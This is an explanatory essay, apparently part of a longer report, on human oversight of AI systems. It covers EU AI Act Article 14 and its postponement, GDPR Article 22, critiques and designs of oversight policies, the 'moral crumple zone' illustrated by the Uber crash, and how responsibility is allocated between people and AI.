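| New staff, training, screen design or workload | The AI's error rate | Errors corrected, wrong overrides, false alarms and time |
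| A new AI model | The test cases and their correct answers | The AI's errors, and people's responses to them |

READY assumes a success rate for human review, so when the reviewers change, its procedure is to recalculate with a new rate. Somebody still has to measure that rate. When the model changes, retesting the AI may take only hours, because a computer can run the stored cases. Retesting people takes much longer, and those who remember the old cases need new ones. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while tests with people take a lot of resources.

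Frequent model updates also limit the reliability an organisation can claim. A hospital that reads 2,000 scans a month would need 15 months to collect 30,000 cases without a failure. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the hospital sees only 6,000 cases with each version, and even a perfect record would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 2,000. To support a stronger claim, the hospital could keep each version longer or pool results with other hospitals that use the same version in the same way.

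## Human oversight in law, and who answers for failures

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, law enforcement and health care. The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Much of Article 14, the Act's main provision on oversight, concerns the fourth premise in the case for combined systems, that the person has the knowledge, time and power to correct an error.

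### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee.

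Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows the original scan beside the software's marks. A measure for the hospital to carry out might be limiting how many scans each radiologist reads in an hour.

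Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer must be able to | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Knows that the software often misses small bleeds |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Knows that an unmarked scan can seem safer than it is |
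| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Knows what an 80 percent probability of a bleed means |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Reports a bleed that the software left unmarked |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Turns off the automatic sorting, so that scans return to their usual order |

Points (a) and (c) concern the overseer's knowledge, while (d) and (e) concern their power. The list has much less about attention or motives, which Sterz and colleagues also consider necessary for effective oversight. Point (b) comes closest, but it requires only awareness, and people can know about a bias and still show it. A provider's warning in the manual may not be enough, since the programmers who checked a coding agent's work left most of its hidden defects in place after a somewhat similar warning.

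Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Article 14 also protects the power to override the AI but does not directly address overrides that make things worse. Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, reports in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that the European Parliament wanted to add that people should not interfere if this would increase the risks or harm performance. The adopted text has no such clause. Laux contrasts the human power to override with "hard automation" in some aircraft, where the flight system can override the pilot to prevent human error. He thinks hard automation might still be lawful for some steps in a larger system, because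 safety is one of the purposes of oversight.

### Two people for one identification

Paragraph 5 requires redundancy for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Like any requirement that two checks agree, the rule reduces false identifications but increases misses. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches and wrongly rejects 10 percent of true ones.

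| | False matches confirmed | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 10% |
| Two people whose errors are independent | 1% | 19% |
| Two people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |

Early police trials in South Wales, which the Act did not cover, produced 2,451 false alerts. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 10% of false alerts, one reviewer would have confirmed about 245 of them. Two independent reviewers would both have confirmed about 25, and two reviewers with correlated errors about 91.

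Only the word "separately" in the rule bears on independence. It seems to rule out two officers deciding together at one screen, but it leaves unclear whether the second may know what the first decided. If that knowledge led the second officer to confirm half of the false matches the first had confirmed, 5 percent would get through.

Two people who never communicate can also make the same mistake. Face recognition software falsely matches faces that it scores as similar, and many of those faces probably look similar to people too. Both reviewers may also have the same blurred image. To make the checks more independent, a deployer could hide the software's match score from both reviewers, hide each reviewer's decision from the other, and give one of them different evidence, such as a second photograph. It could also plant known false matches and count how often both reviewers confirm the same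 one. Paragraph 5 does not explicitly require any of these measures.

The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can treat the double check as disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Lawmakers might reasonably drop the second check if an officer only asks to see someone's identity card, since the card also checks the match. Dropping it before an arrest is harder to justify. The exception lifts only the requirement for a second person, so the rest of Article 14 still applies.

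### What applies in December 2026

None of these duties is binding yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates.

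| Date | Main duties that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices, and a duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material, and marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market |
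| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The literacy duty is the closest thing to an oversight requirement that the Act currently imposes on most employers, and the Omnibus weakened it. Employers originally had to take measures aimed at ensuring their staff's AI literacy, but now the measures only have to support it.

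Many older systems will remain exempt after the new dates. A vendor that first sells a scan-reading program in 2027 can keep selling the same design after August 2028 without complying. The exemption ends when the vendor significantly changes the design, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption gives vendors a reason to put off significant changes, possibly including some that would make a system easier to oversee.

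The delay also leaves time to work out what effective oversight involves. Laux said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026 that the international standards body ISO was writing a standard on human oversight but was not close to finishing it. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guideline on Article 14.

### Decisions made solely by machines

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit is an example. Organisations can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but they must provide safeguards. For decisions based on a contract or consent, these include the right to have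 a human intervene.

| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Solely automated decisions with significant effects on a person | High-risk AI systems, including those that only advise a person |
| Effect of involving a person | Can take the decision outside the article | Does not take the system outside the article |
| Who has the main duty | The organisation that controls the personal data | The provider of the AI |
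| Position in December 2026 | In force | Postponed |

As Laux points out, Article 22 does not cover a university's AI that recommends which applicants to admit if an employee makes the final decision. The employee might approve every recommendation without reading the applications. Guidance from European data protection authorities tries to close this gap by requiring that oversight be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

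In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant credit. This is close to treating the person and the machine as one system, because the test depends on how much the score influences the lender and not only on whether an employee formally decides.

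### The case against requiring human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, as the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials must keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's output, and 7 require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong. He concludes from the research that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them.

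Green argues that this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. A government can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and so avoid fixing or abandoning it. One of his examples is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a risk score from a commercial program. Loomis objected that the company kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to go on using such scores, partly because judges had the discretion to disagree with them. Green also discusses Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false face recognition match and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work.

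Green proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. For example, if tests showed that caseworkers caught few of a benefits algorithm's mistakes, the agency could no longer cite their review as a safeguard. It would have to improve the review, make the algorithm safe enough to use without it, or abandon the plan.

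The evidence supports a weaker claim than Green's: people often check machines badly, but not always. In one US study, workers who screened calls about child welfare were less likely to follow a risk score when a software fault had made it wrong. Working conditions may explain some of the failures. Green told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). An employer can change a schedule but may be unable to give a generalist a specialist's knowledge.

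Research on trust supports his claim about legitimacy. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, by Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatments, one automatically and the other with doctors who review each plan. A growing number of studies suggest that people feel more comfortable with human review like the second hospital's. But if the doctors cannot tell good plans from bad ones, or have no authority to change them, the patients' extra trust is unwarranted. These studies measure people's attitudes to AI, so they do not show how often governments have adopted a bad algorithm because an oversight rule made it acceptable.

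### Designing, testing and checking the overseers

Langer, Baum and Laux share many of Green's concerns and call the AI Act's approach to oversight "at best, empirically naïve", but they want to improve oversight through better design. They argue that an organisation should first decide what the overseer is for, such as catching errors, explaining decisions or giving people someone to appeal to. It should then design the AI, the training and the working conditions for that job, using evidence about how people behave.

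Laux said on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that an employer could hand an overseer two sheets of paper about errors, bias and fundamental rights, then tick a box to record that the overseer had been instructed. To find out whether the instructions worked, the employer would have to test the overseer afterwards. Laux would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy in this way, despite the cost.

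This position partly agrees with Green's, because Green would also accept human oversight supported by evidence. They differ more over what should happen when the evidence is missing. Green would keep the algorithm out of use, whereas the AI Act does not explicitly require a deployer to publish evidence that its overseers catch errors. Green's rule is safer when an algorithm is worse than the process it would replace. But when the existing process is also poor, officials go on making the old mistakes while they wait for evidence. An agency that wants an algorithm may write a favourable justification for it, so the public reviewers would need access to the test data.

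Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who review and correct it afterwards. A doctor who uses an AI's diagnosis is a first-degree overseer, and an auditor who checks the system's logs is a second-degree one. Either kind can be incompetent or have bad incentives, so an organisation has four possible weaknesses to address.

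Laux borrows the remedy from democratic theory. Democracies hold elections and let courts review governments because they do not assume that officials will behave well, and this distrust gives citizens grounds for trust. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* likewise treats a degree of distrust as useful when it is expressed through proper oversight. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

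In a benefits office, justification could mean that caseworkers give reasons for accepting the AI's advice as well as for rejecting it. Periodical mandates could mean that an overseer's appointment expires unless they pass a new test. Collective decisions could require two caseworkers to agree before the office stops someone's payments. Limited competence could prevent the team that bought the AI from auditing it. Justiciability would let a claimant challenge the decision in court, and transparency would require the office to publish how often its overseers correct the AI.

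These measures add checks, so they have the usual weaknesses of redundancy. An auditor who sees only the logs may miss the same errors as the caseworker, and two caseworkers may each rely on the other. Laux describes the principles as general scaffolding for public institutions and does not claim they remove the risk. The principles improve on a rule that only requires a human in the loop because they give someone the job of finding out whether that human is effective.

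### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the overseer is often the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. On the podcast, Laux mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which the first reaction was to blame the pilots.

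In a more difficult case, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman crossing the road in Arizona in 2018. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the last seconds before the crash from the official investigation.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The safety operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian, then repeatedly misclassifies her |
| 1.5 | The car first predicts a collision |
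| 0.2 | The car warns the operator |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

The operator had been streaming a television programme, and a criminal court held her responsible. Uber faced no criminal charge. She had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" suggests, because she could have braked at any time and someone watching the road might have seen the pedestrian. But Uber's software could not classify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and its warning came too late. The company had also given her a job that left her with nothing to do for the 19 minutes before the crash, although the difficulty of staying alert in such jobs was well known. She was to blame for her negligence, but that does not explain why only she was prosecuted for the death.

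Laux adds that blame is easier to assign when the harm happens in one place. After a car crash, it is clear who was in the driver's seat. A job applicant who never gets an interview cannot tell whether to blame the recruiter, the AI's developer or the chief executive. Blame can also spread to the people a decision affects. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite a warning that if patients help to check an AI's diagnosis, they may become scapegoats for its mistakes along with their doctors.

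### Responsibility and explanation

Chiodo and colleagues define three types of human involvement, from trivial monitoring to involved interaction, and argue that lawmakers should distinguish between them. They base these types on the mathematics of computation, in which a program can query an outside source called an "oracle". Here, the person is the oracle.

| Type | What the person can do | Mathematical counterpart | Legal position, according to Chiodo and colleagues |
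|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the program finish or stop it | A total function, whose output does not depend on the oracle | Generally prohibited by GDPR Article 22 for significant decisions, and not "effective" under the AI Act |
| Endpoint action | Give one answer, which becomes the output | A many-one reduction, which consults the oracle once, at the end | What "meaningful" oversight currently means under the GDPR |
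| Involved interaction | Give several answers that affect the result | A Turing reduction, which can consult the oracle repeatedly | Not specified by either law |

They want the law to favour involved interaction, because a person who sees only a finished output may be unable to tell whether it violates anyone's rights. They suggest that questions during the process could have kept the lender's employee in the SCHUFA case from simply following the score.

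The mathematical model leaves out some of what makes oversight hard. A route planner could ask a driver 20 yes-or-no questions, or it could work out the route for every combination of answers and ask the driver to pick one of 1,048,576 options. In the model, that single choice can replace all 20 questions, but no driver could use it. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that more questions can also tire people.

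They also identify a trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. Suppose a bank's program produces a credit score and an employee refuses the loan. The employee clearly made the final decision, but the reasons behind the score are hidden. Now suppose the program asks the employee 12 questions along the way, such as whether to count a gap in employment. The record explains much more about the refusal, but it is harder to tell which answer, or which of the program's own steps, was responsible.

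Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but a bank could reduce it. If the bank kept the program and the applicant's answers, it could change one answer and rerun the program to see whether the applicant would have got the loan. The test could be inconclusive if the changed answer led to new questions that nobody had answered, or if the refusal depended on several answers together. Clear attribution can also be misleading. The employee who signs the refusal is easy to identify but may have had the least information about the score, which is how a moral crumple zone arises.

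Chiodo and colleagues look to British law on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, for cases where nobody can separate the causes. Some victims had worked for several negligent employers, and nobody could prove whose asbestos had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later that year so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of them, because victims could not collect the shares owed by employers that no longer existed.

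A court would need some equivalent of exposure to divide liability for an AI failure in this way, and measurements of how people and the AI perform together could provide one. Suppose tests show that radiologists using a hospital's software miss 10 bleeds in 1,000 with a minute per scan, and 30 with 15 seconds. If the hospital allows only 15 seconds, its schedule accounts for about two thirds of the expected misses, even though nobody can say which patients a slower reading would have saved.
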